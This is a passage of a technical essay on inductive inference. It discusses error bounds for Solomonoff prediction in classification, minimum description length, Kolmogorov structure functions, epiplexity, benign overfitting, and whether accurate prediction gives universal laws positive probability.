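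The theorem applies only when labels follow the rule without exception, and Lattimore and colleagues leave randomly varying labels as an open problem. It also gives no rate at which the errors shrink.

### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 proof has a gap because its step about the vanishing share of programs that halt relies on a result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, which Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version of that result. They prove convergence by another method, which also gives convergence rates.

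They do this with a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each spreads a total probability of at most 1 over strings of 0s and 1s, and may later raise the amounts but never lower them. Alice puts probability on strings that break the pattern, and Bob tries to keep enough on strings that follow it. Alice wins if the ratios of her amounts to Bob's, added up along some sequence that follows the pattern, exceed an agreed limit. A winning strategy for Bob gives an upper limit on the Solomonoff predictor's errors, because M gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any computable strategy gives it. A winning strategy for Alice shows that the errors can be large.

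Let the error on a bit be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to its correct value, and let k be the length in bits of a program for the pattern or the classifier. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

| What follows a rule | Sum of squared errors | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | at most k | at most k |
| Some bits, by a computable pattern | at most k⁴ · 4ᵏ | can grow without limit |
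| The labels, by a classifier with limited running time | at most k³ (log k)⁴ | can grow without limit |
| The labels, with inputs as given conditions | at most k | at most k |

For k = 100, the expression for patterns comes to about 10⁶⁸ and the one for classifiers to about 2 billion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the bound for patterns can be improved. The bound for classifiers is smaller because it uses an idea from Nick Littlestone's 1988 halving algorithm. Suppose a forecaster has 2ᵏ candidate classifiers, one of which is right. Each time, the forecaster predicts what most of the remaining candidates predict, then discards those that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half the candidates, so the forecaster makes at most k mistakes. Because the classifiers have a time limit, a computer can list all the candidates without waiting forever for programs that get stuck.

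If the squared errors have a finite sum, the predictor gives the correct label a probability below one half only finitely often, but the errors themselves may still have an infinite sum. If the error in round n were 1/n, for example, the squares would never add up to more than 1.65, but the errors would add up to 14.4 after a million rounds and keep growing without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that, for infinitely many N, there are N inputs on which the Solomonoff predictor's errors add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)², even when every correct label is 0. This rules out a suggestion by Lattimore and colleagues that the sum might never exceed a constant times the complexity of the rule that assigns the labels.

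However, the growth is so slow that it matters for the theory but not for practical tasks such as sorting films. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the expression is about 1.8 for 2⁶⁴ labels and about 10 for 2¹⁰²⁴, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Treating the inputs as given

The growth disappears if the predictor stops predicting the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use *online algorithmic probability*, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues defined in 2008. This probability doesn't change when an input arrives; it is divided only among the possible labels. Hutter's AIXI uses the same construction, with an agent's actions as the inputs.

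The bound follows from the regret argument for mixtures. The mixture averages over all programs that compute a label from an input, giving a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If a k-bit program gets every label right, the mixture's total log loss on the labels is at most k bits. An error of e adds at least e to the log loss measured in natural logarithms, so the errors add up to at most k ln 2, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. For a 100-bit classifier, k ln 2 is about 69, and the bound holds however the films are chosen.

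This is still sequence prediction in the sense that the forecaster predicts a sequence of labels, with the inputs as side information. But the forecaster needs to distinguish inputs from labels, and the bare sequence x₁ c₁ x₂ c₂ … doesn't mark which are which. Claim 1, read literally, is therefore true of classification, but a predictor of the bare sequence has weaker guarantees than one that takes the inputs as given.

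Solomonoff had in fact proposed such a predictor years before the work on copied bits. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, separates three problems:

- **An ordered sequence.** The task is to predict what comes next, as with daily weather.
- **An unordered set.** The examples might be acceptable sentences of a language, and the task is to say how probable a new sentence is. Each model gives a probability to each sentence, and the forecaster multiplies these together, so the order makes no difference.
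- **Input-output pairs.** The examples are questions with answers, and the task is to answer a new question. Solomonoff's examples include curve fitting and deciding whether a mushroom is edible from its description.

For pairs, Solomonoff uses a mixture of all computable ways of getting an answer's probabilities from a question, again giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If a process of this kind with a k-bit description produces the answers, the expected sum of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, over all the symbols in the answers, is below k ln 2. Unlike the theorems about copied bits, this result allows random answers, and the questions need not follow any process.

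Solomonoff illustrates the role of k with a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small, then gets questions about linguistics. We would expect it to do badly for a while. This is consistent with the bound because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so k is larger.

Solomonoff also considers predicting whole question-answer pairs and deriving the answer from that prediction. He thinks this probably takes more work than necessary, because it exploits regularities in the questions, which the forecaster doesn't need.

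Pairs include sets as a special case, because if every question is blank, the answers are just an unordered set. They also include sequences, because each question can be the entire past and each answer the next item. It therefore works better to reduce sequences to pairs, which loses nothing, than to reduce pairs to sequences as Hutter proposes, which weakens the guarantees.

### When it helps to model the inputs

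Statisticians face a similar choice between *generative* and *discriminative* learning. A generative learner models what the inputs in each class look like, then uses Bayes's rule to find the class that best fits a new input. A discriminative learner looks directly for a rule that separates the classes. To recognize poisonous mushrooms, a generative learner would describe typical poisonous and edible mushrooms, while a discriminative learner would look only for the differences between them.

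Modelling the inputs can reduce the number of examples a classifier needs. In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features within each class as independent, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends their analysis to more than two classes. With n features, naive Bayes needs a number of examples proportional to log n to get close to its own best error rate, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to n. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles the number for naive Bayes and multiplies it by a thousand for logistic regression. But Ng and Jordan also showed that, with unlimited data, generative methods of this type do no better than their discriminative counterparts, and naive Bayes may do worse because its assumption of independence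 is often false.

*Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails* (Long, Servedio and Simon, 2007) constructs a problem that generative learners cannot solve. Under the paper's strict definition, a generative learner must compute one score from the positive examples alone and another from the negative examples alone, then choose the class with the higher score.

The problem has two secret n-bit strings, r and s. One third of the examples show r and are positive, and one third show s and are negative. The rest contain a position i, and are positive if r and s have the same bit there and negative otherwise. A discriminative learner that has seen both strings can label every example correctly.

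At a new position, the generative learner's positive score can depend on the bit of r but not the bit of s, and its negative score can depend on the bit of s but not the bit of r. Let p₀ and p₁ be the positive scores when the bit of r is 0 or 1, and q₀ and q₁ the negative scores when the bit of s is 0 or 1. When the two bits match, correct labelling requires p₀ > q₀ and p₁ > q₁, so p₀ + p₁ > q₀ + q₁. When they differ, it requires p₀ < q₁ and p₁ < q₀, so p₀ + p₁ < q₀ + q₁. No scores can satisfy both inequalities. The learner therefore has to see the positions one by one, and n can be as large as we like.

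Long and colleagues admit that the problem is somewhat contrived. It also isn't evidence against predicting the interleaved sequence, because that predictor receives both classes together. For claim 1, the lesson is only that including the inputs has a drawback, which a good model of the inputs can outweigh when examples are scarce.

### Random examples and hostile ones

The bounds for the Solomonoff predictor hold for inputs in any order, even if an opponent chooses them. Theories of classification usually assume instead that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which can make the same rule much easier to learn.

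A thermostat clicks whenever the temperature is at or above a hidden setting t. The inputs are temperatures, and the label is 1 for a click and 0 for silence. Learning theorists measure the richness of a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules like this one can give a single temperature either label, but they can't label the lower of two temperatures 1 and the higher one 0, so their VC dimension is 1.

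Suppose someone draws n + 1 temperatures independently. The forecaster sees the labels of the first n and guesses any setting that fits them. The forecaster can mislabel the last temperature only if it lies between the highest one labelled 0 and the lowest one labelled 1. In that case, the last temperature is either the highest 0 or the lowest 1 among all n + 1. Independent draws are equally likely to come in any order, so the probability that one of those two comes last is at most 2/(n + 1). After 999 examples, the probability of a mistake is at most 0.2 percent, whatever the true setting is and however the temperatures are distributed. The expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is below 20.

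Suppose an adversary chooses the temperatures and there are 1,024 possible settings. The adversary picks a temperature that splits the settings in half, waits for the forecaster's prediction, and announces the opposite label. That leaves 512 settings that fit the labels so far, then 256, and so on, so the forecaster makes 10 mistakes before only one setting is left. No adversary can force more than 10 mistakes on a forecaster who uses the halving algorithm. A mixture of the 1,024 settings with equal weights also makes at most 10 mistakes, because its total log loss is at most 10 bits and each mistake adds at least 1 bit. If the setting can be any real number, the adversary never runs out of settings and can force a mistake in every round.

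Whether the temperatures are random or chosen by an adversary, the forecaster is uncertain only about those in a gap between two temperatures. Once the gap is small, random temperatures rarely fall in it, but the adversary always picks one that does. Each mistake reveals roughly one more binary digit of the setting t. The Solomonoff predictor can therefore make only a limited number of mistakes if t has a short program, but the limit grows with the program's length. The bound of 2/(n + 1) for random examples is the same for every t.

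Writing classification as a sequence doesn't make random examples harder to learn from, but it leaves out the information that they are independent draws. A theorem that holds for every order of the examples can't depend on their independence. The forecaster has to supply that information by choosing suitable models.

### When lower log loss means more mistakes

Random examples do not remove every difficulty. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, show that a Bayesian learner can keep making more mistakes than the best rule it considers, however many examples it sees. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that picks the rule giving the shortest description of the data.)

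The learner has an infinite list of classifiers, c₀, c₁, c₂, …, each with a positive starting weight. Bayes's rule requires probabilities, but a classifier only gives labels, so the learner assumes that the best classifier is wrong with the same probability θ on every input. It then averages over the classifiers and the possible values of θ.

To put numbers on their example, suppose 30 percent of inputs are easy and 70 percent are hard. Classifier c₀ is wrong on 20 percent of inputs of either kind. All the others are right on every easy input and no better than a coin flip on the hard ones, so each is wrong 35 percent of the time. About 0.7m of the first m examples are hard. The probability that any given one of these others got all the hard examples right is about 2^(−0.7m), so one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so of them has probably made no mistakes.

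If the starting weights fall off slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, the lucky classifier's starting weight adds about 0.70m bits to its total loss. Its predictions add almost nothing, because they have all been correct. The model based on c₀ loses about 0.72 bits per example, even with θ set to the correct value of 0.2, so for large m the lucky classifier has more weight. It will soon make errors on new examples, but by then another classifier further down the list will have a perfect record by chance.

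The regret bound still holds here, so the mixture's log loss is at most about 0.70 bits per example, which is lower than c₀'s. Two simple forecasters show how a lower log loss can go with more mistakes. One gives the correct label a probability of one on easy inputs and gives each label a probability of one half on hard ones. It loses 0.70 bits per example and is wrong 35 percent of the time. The other always gives c₀'s label a probability of 0.8. It loses 0.72 bits per example but is wrong only 20 percent of the time.

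This weakens the argument from decisions, in which the farmer and the picnicker could use the same forecast equally well because each could apply their own losses to it. Here, someone who wants to make few mistakes should prefer the forecaster with the higher log loss. Hutter's bound on the extra loss from acting on the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes that the true process is in the model class.

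Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, the learner's error rate can be nearly 16 percentage points higher, the largest gap their construction allows. They also use the log-loss guarantee to derive an upper limit on the learner's average error rate. In this case the limit is 72 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The result depends on several conditions:

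- **The list of classifiers is very rich.** It has infinite VC dimension. With a finite VC dimension, the weight would settle on the best classifier.
- **The starting weights fall off slowly.** If they fall as 1/kᵈ with d greater than 1, the largest possible gap is smaller, although some gap remains possible when the best classifier's error rate is close enough to zero.
- **The model class is misspecified.** In the example, the model based on c₀ is false because the other classifiers' unanimous answers reveal the label of every easy input. If that model were true, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would ensure that c₀ ended up with all the weight. Grünwald and Langford give a second version in which no classifier of any kind could beat c₀, but c₀ is wrong only on hard inputs. The learner fails there too, because it assumes that errors are equally likely on all inputs.

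Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have seldom applied this conversion to classifiers that output only labels. The main exception is decision trees, where Bayesians usually allow a different error rate in each branch. This avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger set of models. A learner can also avoid the failure with the same list and weights by choosing the classifier that minimizes its observed error rate plus the penalty √((ln(1/w) + ln m)/2m), where w is the classifier's starting weight. In the example, the lucky guesser's penalty alone is about 0.49, while the sum for c₀ approaches 0.2, so the learner picks c₀. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the best available error rate for any positive starting weights, as long as the examples are independent draws.

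*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) calls the original models "quite artificial", but reports that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in ordinary linear regression in 2017. Even with finitely many sets of models to choose from, the method could pick very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes before it settled on the best. One remedy is to update more cautiously, multiplying each weight by the model's probability for the outcome raised to a power η below 1. With η = 1/2, c₀ in the example loses 0.36m bits to its mistakes instead of 0.72m, while the lucky guesser still starts about 0.70m bits behind, so c₀ wins. Standard Bayesian updating can't learn a good value of η from the data, but Grünwald's "Safe Bayesian" algorithm can.

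## Must a predictor separate structure from noise?

Claim 3 is that a predictor need not decide how much of the variation in the data is structure rather than noise. A standard way to decide is to measure both the model and the leftover noise in bits. Log loss is also measured in bits, so we can use the same data to compare a forecaster who decides with one who doesn't.

### Two codes for 1,000 tosses

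Suppose a sender has a record of 1,000 coin tosses, 800 of them ones, and wants to transmit it in as few bits as possible. If a model assigns the record probability p, the sender can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, which is the model's total log loss on the record. The receiver needs the model to decode the message, so a *two-part code* contains a description of the model followed by the data encoded with that model.

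Suppose the possible models are 32 coins, with biases of 0, 1/31, 2/31 and so on up to 1. Naming one takes 5 bits. The closest to 0.8 is 25/31, which encodes the record in 722.1 bits, for a total of 727.1 bits. With only four biases to choose from, naming one takes 2 bits, but the closest is 2/3 and the total rises to 787 bits. With 1,024 biases, naming one takes 10 bits and the total is 732 bits. The best precision for n tosses is roughly 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits here. More precision would be wasted, because 1,000 tosses are too few to reliably distinguish a bias of 0.80 from one of 0.81.

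In a *one-part code*, the sender and receiver run the same predictor, such as Laplace's rule, and the message contains no separate description of a model. Before each toss, both compute the same forecast. The sender uses it to encode the outcome, the receiver uses it to decode the outcome, and both then update their predictors. The length of the message is the predictor's total log loss. For Laplace's rule, this is log₂ 1,001 (10.0 bits) plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to arrange 800 ones among 1,000 tosses (716.9 bits), for a total of 726.9 bits.

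The one-part and two-part codes are nearly equal in length because of the regret bound. If describing a model takes L bits, and no description is the beginning of another, a mixture can give that model a weight of 2^(−L). The mixture's regret relative to the model is then at most L bits. The one-part code is therefore never longer than the best two-part code built from the same models, so someone who cares only about total log loss has no reason to state a model first.

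We can still find the split between structure and noise inside the one-part code. After the last toss, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 801/1,002, or 0.799. A forecaster who had used that probability from the start would have lost 721.9 bits. The one-part code's other 5.0 bits come from having to learn the bias, and the two-part code needs about as many to state it. This supports the weaker reading of claim 3, that a predictor doesn't have to separate the two in a step of its own.

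Neither code shows that the remaining 722 bits are noise. If the record is 11110 repeated 200 times, it contains exactly 800 ones, and both codes still use 727 bits. The codes also don't explain why this coin favours ones. The two-part code uses no extra bits, yet it gives the receiver a statement they can criticize, teach to someone else or try on another coin from the same mint. Log loss doesn't measure these uses, so a tie in log loss isn't evidence that the two codes give equal understanding.

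### Minimum description length

In terms of codes, MDL picks the model with the shortest two-part code. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, illustrates it with Markov chains. In a chain of order k, the probability of the next bit depends on the k bits before it, so a sender has to state 2ᵏ probabilities. With 5 bits for each, the record 11110 11110 … gives these approximate lengths, leaving out the few bits needed to state k and the first k tosses:

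| Order of the chain | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 722 | 727 |
| 1 | 10 | 649 | 659 |
| 2 | 20 | 551 | 571 |
| 3 | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

MDL selects order 4, because the last four bits always determine the next one. Order 5 predicts equally well but takes twice as many bits to describe. A mixture over all these chains would also find the pattern, losing at most about 80 bits. The noise in the record falls from 722 bits to none as we admit more models, although the record stays the same.

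### An ideal separation

If the noise depends on the models we allow, we might try allowing all of them. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this in the 1970s. His models are finite sets of strings, with no probabilities. To describe a string x, the sender describes a set S that contains x, then gives the position of x in S, which takes log₂|S| bits. *Kolmogorov's structure function* gives the fewest bits left over for the position when the model may use at most k bits:

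h(k) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k

Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S. Three records of 1,000 bits show how the function behaves:

- For 11110 repeated, h falls to zero as soon as k is large enough for a short program that prints the record.
- For fair coin flips, the set of all 1,000-bit strings is a very simple model and leaves 1,000 bits. Each further bit spent on the model, for instance to fix the first toss, saves only one bit of the remainder.
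- For 500 coin flips followed by 500 zeros, a kind of example that Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, use, a simple model is the set of all strings whose second half is zeros. It leaves 500 bits, which again fall by one for each bit added to the model.

No two-part description of x can be much shorter than K(x), the length of the shortest program for x. An ideal separation reaches that length with the simplest possible model, where a model is a set containing x. The model captures every regularity in x, and x is a typical member of the set, so the remainder can't be compressed further. The model has to be the simplest because the set containing only x also gives a short enough description, but it treats all the noise as structure.

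In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi uses computable functions instead of sets as models, and calls the length of the smallest such model the *sophistication* of x. In his example of a table of astronomical observations, the model is the law of gravity with its parameter settings, and the remainder is the measurement errors. A long run of coin flips has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity but a sophistication of about zero, since all its information is accidental.

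The best model of the data need not be its true source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, imagine 100,000 fair coin flips that all come out 0. The fair coin did produce the data, but a method that named it as the source would be a bad one. They prove that, for any limit on model complexity, the shortest two-part description selects the best-fitting model within that limit, whether or not the true source is among the candidates. But no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the result describes an ideal rather than a procedure. Vereshchagin and Shen add that the theory starts from one finished string and does not cover cases where people mainly want a forecast, such as next month's oil price.

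### Why the ideal boundary collapses

Epstein argues that this separation fails for almost every string, because one uninformative kind of model fits them all. For a string x whose shortest program has k bits, we can run all programs of up to k bits side by side and list their outputs in order of appearance. The model is the first 2ʲ strings on the list, with j as large as the list's length allows, so it covers at least half of the list. If x is in the model, a sender can describe the model with little more than the numbers k and j, which takes a few dozen bits even when k is a million. Giving the position of x takes another j bits, and the total is close to k, the shortest length possible.

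The model therefore meets the standard for an ideal separation, but it contains almost no information about x except how far x can be compressed. A novel and a weather record of equal complexity could have the same model. In the astronomical example, the law of gravity would be in the remainder, which is supposed to contain only noise.

Strings that appear late in the list need a larger model. Using a theorem by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, Epstein shows that the model is large only if x contains a lot of information about which programs eventually stop. Such strings exist mathematically, because Vereshchagin and Vitányi had proved that structure functions of every permissible shape exist. Epstein uses a postulate of Leonid Levin's to argue that nobody will find one in nature. The postulate is open to dispute, but the result for almost all strings doesn't depend on it. Vereshchagin and Shen also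 show that simple random processes are unlikely to produce exceptions. The probability that a string drawn from a distribution P falls more than c bits short of being typical of P is at most 2^(−c), so if P is simple, the string almost certainly has a simple model that fits it.

Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on which models we allow and how we encode them. He compares this to Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be open to refutation. The class of all finite sets can give nearly every string a short description, so we learn nothing from its success on a particular string. Success with Markov chains is informative because they can fail to give a string a short description.

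Restricting the class of models, however, can make a predictor miss simple structure. For example, writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another produces a sequence in which every block of a given length appears equally often in the long run. A Markov chain of any fixed order therefore predicts it no better than a fair coin in the long run. To someone who allows only Markov chains, the whole sequence is noise, although a very short program prints it. The boundary between structure and noise thus depends on which models somebody chooses to allow before seeing the data.

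### A boundary set by computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a less arbitrary restriction, which is to allow every model that the observer has time to run. Let X be the data, treated as random, and consider all programs P that can compute probabilities for X and draw samples within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

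where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data. This is the two-part code with a time limit. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and measures structure. The expected log loss of P* is the *time-bounded entropy* and measures noise.

A pseudorandom generator shows how a time limit can make regular data look like noise. Suppose a program expands a secret, random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the program, so an observer with unlimited time would find it highly regular. But if the generator is secure, an observer with a practical amount of time and no access to the seed can't predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer, nearly all of the million bits count as noise,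 and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate uses the subtraction we made for Laplace's rule. They add up the network's loss on each batch of data just before training on it, then subtract the final network's loss on the same data. If the loss falls a long way over a long period, the network has learned a lot of structure. They concede that this is a heuristic, since it doesn't produce a code for the network.

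One experiment uses elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset had 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, so the data had little structure and little noise. Under rule 30, training made no progress, so the data looked like pure noise. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicated a lot of structure and some noise. The programs that generated the three datasets are almost identical, so program length doesn't determine how much a bounded observer can learn from the output.

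Rule 54 also shows that a predictor may need more structure than the generating process has. A network with enough computing power can apply the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. One with less has to find shortcuts, such as recognizing patterns that move along the row and learning what happens when they collide. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the intermediate rows. As computing power grew, epiplexity rose at first. Below a certain threshold, the best available predictor was more complex than the rule itself. Above it, the step-by-step networks became the better choice and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule.

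Two networks can also differ in what they learn in ways that can't be seen from their losses. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. The second format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, presumably because working out the moves from the position requires a better grasp of the board. After further training on new tasks, networks from both formats did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second format were much better at judging which side was ahead. This is one experiment in one game, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. But the result suggests that the remark about understanding applies to trained predictors too, since the networks with the higher loss had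 learned more that helped them on another task.

Researchers have made similar measurements on ordinary data. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, over 99 percent of the information in a collection of small images was noise, mostly the exact values of pixels. English text had the most structure, followed by chess games, but structure was a tiny fraction of the information even in text.

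In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a more rigorous way to measure what a network has learned. The one-part code used for training data must specify every data point exactly, including the noise. In requential coding, a "student" network generates candidate training examples from its own forecasts, and a "teacher" network trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the two networks make nearly the same predictions. It used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the one-part code.

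Qiu and colleagues found that among networks that reached the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, despite having up to about 100 times as many parameters. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how much structure it contains. Text again had more structure than images, while random strings and simple repetitions had very little.

Epiplexity makes the boundary between structure and noise less arbitrary, but the boundary still depends on the observer. Estimates of epiplexity also depend on the type of network and how well it was trained, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that both ways of estimating it take too much computation to guide training batch by batch. A forecaster doesn't need to know the epiplexity of the data to predict well. In these experiments, the networks were trained only to minimize loss, and the researchers estimated the split between structure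 and noise afterwards.

### Learners that fit the noise exactly

Learners that fit the noise in their data are a good test of whether a predictor must separate structure from noise, because some predict badly and others predict almost perfectly. The polynomial that passes through every measurement is one that predicts badly, and it is the standard warning against ignoring noise.

Suppose a fixed rule determines which mushrooms are poisonous, but someone has flipped 10 percent of the recorded labels at random. A forecaster who knows the rule will disagree with 10 percent of the labels, and nobody can do better. The *nearest-neighbour rule* gives a new mushroom the label of the most similar recorded one. It reproduces every label in the record, including the flipped ones. With enough examples, the nearest neighbour nearly always has the same true label as the new mushroom. The forecast then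 disagrees with the new mushroom's recorded label only when exactly one of the two labels has been flipped, which happens 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). More data can't reduce this error rate. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, in the long run, the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest attainable rate.

A majority vote removes most of the excess error. The error rate is 12.2 percent with three neighbours and 10.02 percent with eleven, because six or more of the eleven labels are rarely wrong at once. Voting in effect separates structure from noise, since the majority overrules most of the flipped labels.

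Now suppose the learner uses the vote of eleven unless a new mushroom is identical in every measurement to a recorded one, in which case it repeats the recorded label. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, this learner fits every flipped label exactly. But if the measurements are precise enough that no two mushrooms are ever identical, its error rate on new mushrooms is still 10.02 percent. Fitting the noise therefore does no harm in itself. The harm depends on how far a wrong label's influence extends. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, each flipped label affects all the mushrooms closest to it, while here it affects a single point.

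The exception is a trick, but something similar happens in ordinary linear regression. Suppose we have 1,000 noisy measurements, one useful feature, and 100,000 weak features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and we choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. A modest coefficient on the useful feature accounts for the real pattern, and the fit spreads the noise in tiny amounts over the 100,000 irrelevant features. On a new case, those features take unrelated values, so their contributions largely cancel. For n measurements and p irrelevant features, the expected squared error rises by about n/(p − n) times the variance of the noise, which here is about 1 percent of that variance. With only 1,100 irrelevant features, the same formula gives an increase of ten times the variance, which would ruin the forecasts.

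Peter Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved general conditions under which this works. Roughly speaking:

- The number of strong directions in the data, like the useful feature, must be small compared with the number of examples.
- The weak directions must far outnumber the examples and be similar enough in size that no few of them absorb most of the noise.
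- The total variance of the weak directions must be small compared with the number of examples times the variance of the strong ones. Otherwise the weak directions absorb part of the real pattern too. If each irrelevant feature has a variance of 1/10,000 and the useful one has a variance of 1, the useful coefficient comes out about 1 percent too small.

These conditions are demanding, and trained networks often don't come close to meeting them. Neil Mallinar and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep networks trained until they fit noisy data exactly usually fall between the harmless and the ruinous cases, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Stopping training early made the overfitting harmless. For language models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, Qiu and colleagues used the training loss and the length of the network's code to calculate an upper limit on the loss on new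 text. The limit was lowest after about one pass through the data. After that, the code grew fast enough to outweigh the continued fall in training loss. A rising upper limit doesn't prove that the true loss rose, but we would expect one if the network was memorizing noise.

In sequence prediction, reproducing old labels doesn't improve a forecaster's score, and log loss penalizes mistaking noise for structure. A nearest-neighbour forecaster who is certain of each label has an infinite loss at the first mistake. If the forecaster instead gives the neighbour's label a probability of 0.82, the average loss is 0.68 bits per mushroom, compared with 0.47 bits for a forecaster who knows the rule and how often labels are flipped. To get close to 0.47, a forecaster has to give probabilities close to 0.9 and 0.1, which requires getting the amount of noise right but not deciding which recorded labels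 were wrong.

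## Does accurate prediction lead to the true model?

A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule of succession can be almost certain that the next raven will be black and still give zero probability to the law that all ravens in an endless supply are black. After 1,000 black ravens, the rule gives a probability of 0.999 that the next one will be black and about one half that the next 1,000 will all be black.

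Assuming a finite number of ravens doesn't help much. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a world with a million ravens. After the forecaster sees 1,000 ravens, all black, the rule gives the law that all ravens are black a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent. The forecaster is then nearly certain that some raven isn't black, even though most people would count the evidence as strong support for the law.

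A law that allows some exceptions gets a higher probability than a strict one. According to Hutter, after n black ravens the probability that at least a share 1 − ε of all ravens is black is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. After 1,000 black ravens, the forecaster can be 99.996 percent sure that at least 99 percent of ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter object to keeping only such approximate laws. They argue that strict laws would then either be meaningless or have probability zero, and that giving them probability zero means being certain that every generalization has an exception.

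### Carnap's engineer

Carnap's inductive logic (*On Inductive Logic*, 1945) gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule in the simplest case. Carnap accepted that laws have zero probability in an infinite universe, but he denied that this matters, because people who rely on a law seldom need the law itself.

Carnap's example is an engineer who is building a bridge and calls the laws of mechanics very reliable. Carnap takes the engineer to mean only that this bridge, or any of the bridges in the engineer's lifetime, won't be a counterexample, not that the laws hold at every point in space and time. He therefore measures a law's reliability by its *instance confirmation*, the probability that one new case will obey it. Anyone can calculate this directly from the counts of past cases, without using the law. Carnap thought that people had generally overestimated the role of universal statements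 in induction. Hutter later recommended the same direct step from data to forecast.

The reply works for the next bridge but less well for many bridges. Carnap also mentions all the bridges that engineers will build over the next thousand years. If all 1,000 bridges so far have stood, Laplace's rule gives only even odds that the next 1,000 will all stand. The rule supports high confidence only when the new cases are few compared with the past ones.

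Instance confirmation can also be high for a law known to be false. Carnap points out that it approaches 1 as the sample grows if the number of counterexamples stays fixed. After 999 white swans and one black one, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998, that the next swan is white. "All swans are white" is then highly reliable in Carnap's sense, which may be all the engineer needs, even though the black swan shows it is false.

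### Giving a law a positive probability

Hutter's alternative is to give the law some weight from the start. In his simplest version, half of the weight goes to the law that all ravens are black and half to Laplace's mixture of all possible proportions. The law gives n black ravens a probability of 1, and Laplace's mixture gives them 1/(n + 1). By Bayes's rule, the probability of the law after n black ravens is

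½ ÷ [½ + ½ · 1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 black ravens, the two forecasters compare as follows:

| | Laplace's rule | Half the weight on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Next raven is black | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Next 1,000 are all black | 0.50 | 0.9995 |
| All ravens are black | 0 | 0.999 |
| Total log loss so far | 9.97 bits | 1.00 bit |

If a white raven turns up, the second forecaster's probabilities become exactly those of Laplace's rule. The extra weight on the law has then added 1 bit to the forecaster's total loss.

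The last two rows of the table are connected because the probability that a forecaster gives to a run of n black ravens is 2 to the power of minus the total log loss on that run. An endless run therefore has a probability above zero exactly when the total loss stays below some limit as n grows. With Laplace's rule, the loss is log₂(n + 1), which has no limit, so an endless run has probability zero. Carnap was right that someone can forecast single ravens well without believing in a law. But whether or not we call it a belief, a predictor whose total loss on lawful data stays below some limit gives the law a positive probability.

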